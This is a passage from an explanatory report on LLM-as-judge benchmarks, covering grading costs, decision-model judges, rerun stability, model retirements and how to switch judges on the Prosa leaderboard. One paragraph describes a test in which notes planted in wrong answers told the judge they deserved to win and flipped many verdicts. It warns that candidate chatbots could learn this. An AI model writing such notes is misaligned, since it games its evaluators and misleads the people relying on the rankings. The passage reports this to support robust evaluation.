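The extra calls improved accuracy little in that study. Grading whole rubrics instead of single criteria made a significant difference in only four of 27 comparisons, two for the better and two for the worse. Pan and colleagues found a much larger benefit when GPT-4.1 graded disputed criteria one at a time and gave reasons. In the table, their most accurate format costs ten times as much as the one Prosa used.

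### Prosa's bills

| Judge | Bill for 16 candidates | Per candidate | Verdicts per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $113 | $7.1 | 1,190 |
| Sabiá-4 | $66 | $4.1 | 2,040 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $34 | $2.1 | 3,960 |

Malaquias Junior and colleagues compare their $2.1 with the $20 per candidate that Arena-Hard's developers reported for 500 prompts. The gap is even wider per prompt, with Arena-Hard at 4 cents and theirs at 0.2 cents. Part of the gap arises because Arena-Hard's judge reads two answers instead of one. If it compares them in both orders and writes 300 tokens each time, the formula gives about three times the cost of a whole rubric at the same prices. The rest of the gap reflects different prompts, different judges and two years of falling prices. The Prosa paper doesn't name the judge used for the $20 figure, which matters because GPT-4.1 cost 3.3 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash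 for identical work.

A fair comparison would use the same judge and conversations for both methods. Judging from the invented figures above, a rubric and a holistic score would then cost about the same. Malaquias Junior and colleagues' better argument is that narrow criteria make a cheap judge good enough. Gemini 3 Flash did reproduce GPT-4.1's ranking, but without human labels this shows only that the two judges agree.

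The $2.1 also leaves out the cost of building the benchmark. GPT-5.2 wrote criteria for 1,000 conversations, and three judges then graded 16 candidates to produce the verdicts used for filtering. That grading cost $213 for the 981 conversations that remained after filtering. Including all 12,920 original criteria, as the filters required, would add about 15% under the assumptions above. The check for unstable criteria took three more runs with GPT-4.1, which cost about $21. Altogether, the grading behind the filters cost as much as grading at least 110 new candidates with Gemini 3 Flash. This is still a small sum, and far less than it would cost to have physicians write the criteria, as they did for HealthBench.

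Generating the answers can cost more than grading them. At the prices in the table, a candidate that writes 600 tokens per answer costs $3.9 to run, compared with $2.5 for the judge. A candidate that reasons at length costs much more.

The main obstacle to a more precise ranking is the supply of suitable conversations, not money. If the difference between two candidates' scores on a conversation has a standard deviation of 25 points, as guessed earlier, reducing the standard error of their average gap to 0.25 points would take about 10,000 conversations. Gemini 3 Flash could grade those for about $22 per candidate, but only 1,355 conversations out of 3.2 million logs passed Prosa's checks.

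### Judges that return only probabilities

Jev and similar "decision models" reduce the cost further by returning probabilities instead of text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested when decision models can replace language models as judges. It compared 14 decision models with Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. The decision models chose the best of two or four responses, checked each response against a list of yes/no questions, or checked whether its final answer agreed with a reference answer from GPT-5.6. The table gives the accuracy of the worst and best decision models.

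| Test | Choosing an answer (%) | Yes/no checklist (%) | Reference answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (hard correctness) | 66.6 to 84.6 | 67.7 to 84.3 | 82.0 to 93.4 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 64.0 to 88.5 | 78.5 to 87.8 | – |
| RewardBench 2 (best of four) | 57.3 to 87.0 | 67.0 to 84.7 | 60.6 to 82.8 |

The checklist brought the judges' accuracy much closer together on LLMBar, mainly by helping the weaker judges, but barely did so on JudgeBench. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote part of each checklist under instructions not to solve the problem, so a judge still had to work out whether an answer was correct. The reference answer supplied the information needed to judge this. Prosa's criteria, like the reference answer, are meant to contain the facts the judge needs.

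On all five tests of choosing between answers, five of the decision models were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 reached 93.1% on JudgeBench, well above any decision model without a reference. Most of the decision models matched that result when given a reference.

The saving is largest when many answers share a reference. In one of Subramanian's tests, each prompt came with 16 answers, as many as Prosa has candidates. One reference from GPT-5.6 and 16 calls to Jev cost about half a cent per prompt. Grading the answers directly cost 8.3 cents with GPT-5.6 (using reasoning) and 13.1 cents with Opus. At these rates, 981 prompts would cost about $5 with Jev, $81 with GPT-5.6 and $128 with Opus. Jev picked a correct answer for 90.8% of prompts, GPT-5.6 for 91.2% and Opus for 94.6%.

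Those percentages come from prompts with a single correct answer, which most chat requests lack. On RewardBench 2, where many prompts have no single correct answer, 11 of the 14 models did worse with a reference than with a checklist. Decision models also did poorly on long inputs. Two of the best, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were right on 70.8% of long comparisons, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

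Some judges are also easy to manipulate. Subramanian added a note to wrong answers telling the judge that the answer had passed a check and deserved to win. The note reversed less than 5% of correct verdicts for five judges, but 17% to 49% for the other nine, including 23% for Jev. A leaderboard would need to test for this before using one of these judges, since a candidate chatbot could learn to write such notes.

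A decision model can also grade every case and pass the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. On LLMBar, Perplexity's Decider passed 17% of cases to Opus and matched the accuracy of Opus alone at about a fifth of the cost. In a ranking, though, the stronger judge would grade a larger share of some candidates' answers than of others'. If that judge is also stricter, a candidate whose answers are passed on more often will lose points for that reason alone.

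### Running the same judge again

Engineers assessing a measuring instrument separate three sources of variation: the items measured, the instrument, and repeated readings. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, apply this approach to panels of judges. Three separate questions apply to a leaderboard: whether the same judge gives the same scores again, whether a new version of that judge does, and whether a different judge does. Prosa's identical ranks are evidence on only part of the third question.

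*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* sent the same request twice for about a tenth of its answers. The right-hand column covers the two sets that had only yes/no criteria, with 137 verdicts per judge.

| Judge | All verdicts that changed (%) | Yes/no verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.1 | 6.6 |

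Yes/no verdicts were about twice as stable as verdicts overall, most of which used scales with three to five levels. Part of the difference arises because a judge with fewer options has fewer ways to change its verdict.

Changes of this size have little effect on a large benchmark. Suppose 5% of yes/no verdicts change between runs, independently and equally often in each direction. A score based on n verdicts then shifts by a typical amount (one standard deviation) of

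100 × √(0.05 / n) points.

With Prosa's 8,408 verdicts, a rerun would typically shift one candidate's score by 0.24 points and the gap between two candidates by about 0.34. GPT-4o leads GPT-4o Mini by half a point, so a rerun would reverse their order about 7% of the time. Verdicts on the same answer may change together, which would raise that figure, but Prosa's filter for unstable criteria should lower it. Totals in the ASSERT audit were similarly stable when GPT-5.5 regraded its own transcripts.

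Two of the three judges in the table ran at temperature 0; the third, Luna, doesn't allow that setting. At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most likely token, which removes deliberate randomness, but its calculations can still vary slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of additions on a shared server can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

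Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Jev's results fit this explanation. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, always on criteria where its probability of a pass was close to 50%. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict has many more chances to diverge, because one different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different argument. Requests may also reach different machines. The routing service split DeepSeek's main run on seven of the nine sets among 11 providers, which may not all run the model in the same way.

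Decision models seem steadier. Subramanian sent 50 requests twice to each of five models. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so 96% of the time. Only Perplexity's Decider returned exactly the same probabilities throughout.

### New versions and retired judges

A model's name doesn't always identify a fixed model. Google scheduled the name "gemini-pro-latest" to switch from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6 March 2026 (Jessie, 2026, *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Is Being Deprecated*). A benchmark that used this name for its judge would have changed judges even if its code stayed the same. Different versions of a model can also score differently. Subramanian measured 82.3% for Jev 1.14 on JudgeBench and cites an earlier study that found 78.6% for Jev 1.13, although the two studies may have asked their questions differently.

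Using a dated version of a judge model avoids silent changes only until the provider withdraws that version. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, one of Prosa's three judges, on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Developers complained on OpenAI's forum about the short notice and the lack of a replacement that behaves the same way.

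OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna instead. Of the five judges in Han and Kim's test, Luna agreed least with human voters. That test used pairwise verdicts, so Luna may do better with criteria, but it may not reproduce GPT-4.1's scores.

It is less clear how long the other two judges will remain available. When Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about retirement dates on Google's developer forum, in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, the reply as of September 2026 was that Gemini 3 Flash had no shutdown date and that preview models get at least two weeks' notice. This may have changed, since Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists further Gemini retirements that Google announced on 1 December. It is also unclear whether Maritaca AI has set an end date for Sabiá-4, the judge used for Prosa's published scores.

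Many other evaluations have the same weakness. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that relying on a single judge was widespread. It lists 26 of them as using a GPT model as a judge.

### What to keep

| What developers keep | What it preserves | What it doesn't preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen criteria | The content of the test | How a judge interprets them |
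| Stored answers | The chance to regrade old candidates with any judge | Access to the candidates for new questions |
| A dated judge version | The same model while the provider offers it | Identical verdicts, or access after shutdown |
| An open-weight judge | The model itself, for as long as someone can run it | Identical verdicts on different hardware or software |

Stored answers matter most when the judge has to change, and they can be impossible to replace once the models that produced them are shut down. Google planned to shut down Gemini 3 Pro, third on the leaderboard, on 9 March 2026, two months before the Prosa paper appeared. GPT-5 Mini, in second place, shuts down on 11 December 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini shut down on the same day as GPT-4.1, which is also a candidate. Of Prosa's six OpenAI candidates, only GPT-5.2 has no shutdown date on OpenAI's list.

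Malaquias Junior and colleagues released their criteria, code and filter results, but they don't mention releasing the candidates' answers. Without those answers, no future judge can regrade the candidates that have been shut down. Once GPT-4.1 is shut down, no one will be able to apply the same stability filter to new criteria either.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight judge, such as Perplexity's Decider, so using one protects a leaderboard from a provider's decisions. The leaderboard's developers also need to record the software, settings and exact prompt, since changing any of them can alter verdicts.

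### Switching judges on an existing leaderboard

Suppose a developer grades a new candidate with a judge that is 5 points more lenient than Sabiá-4 but ranks every candidate in the same order. In the table, the old candidates' scores from Sabiá-4 are real and the rest are invented.

| Candidate | Score from Sabiá-4 | Score from the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.9 | 78.9 |
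| Sabiá-4 | 70.2 | 75.2 |
| New candidate | 69.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 67.7 | 72.7 |

Both judges rank the new candidate fourth of these five. But if the developer adds the candidate's score of 74.0 to the existing leaderboard, it ranks second, ahead of Qwen3-30B with 73.9. Judges can differ by more than five points. In several 2026 benchmarks, the strictest and most lenient judges were 8 to 10 points apart.

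Judges that are equally lenient on average can still cause the same problem if one spreads its scores more widely. On Prosa, the other two judges' scores span an average of about 5.4 points more than Sabiá-4's. A judge with that wider spread but the same midpoint as Sabiá-4 would score the best candidate about 2.7 points higher and the worst about 2.7 points lower, so a strong new candidate would look better than it should next to the old scores, and a weak one would look worse.

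Regrading the 16 old candidates with Gemini 3 Flash would cost about $34, so it is worth doing if their answers still exist. With a more expensive judge, a developer could regrade five or six old candidates from across the score range and fit a line that converts new scores into old ones. In the example, the conversion would subtract 5 points.

Converting scores with a line corrects for leniency and for a wider or narrower spread, but not for favouritism. If the new judge gives its own developer's models 3 extra points, a new model from that developer keeps them after the conversion. The problem might not show up in the old candidates' scores, especially if none of them comes from that developer. A judge from another developer should therefore grade the new model as well.
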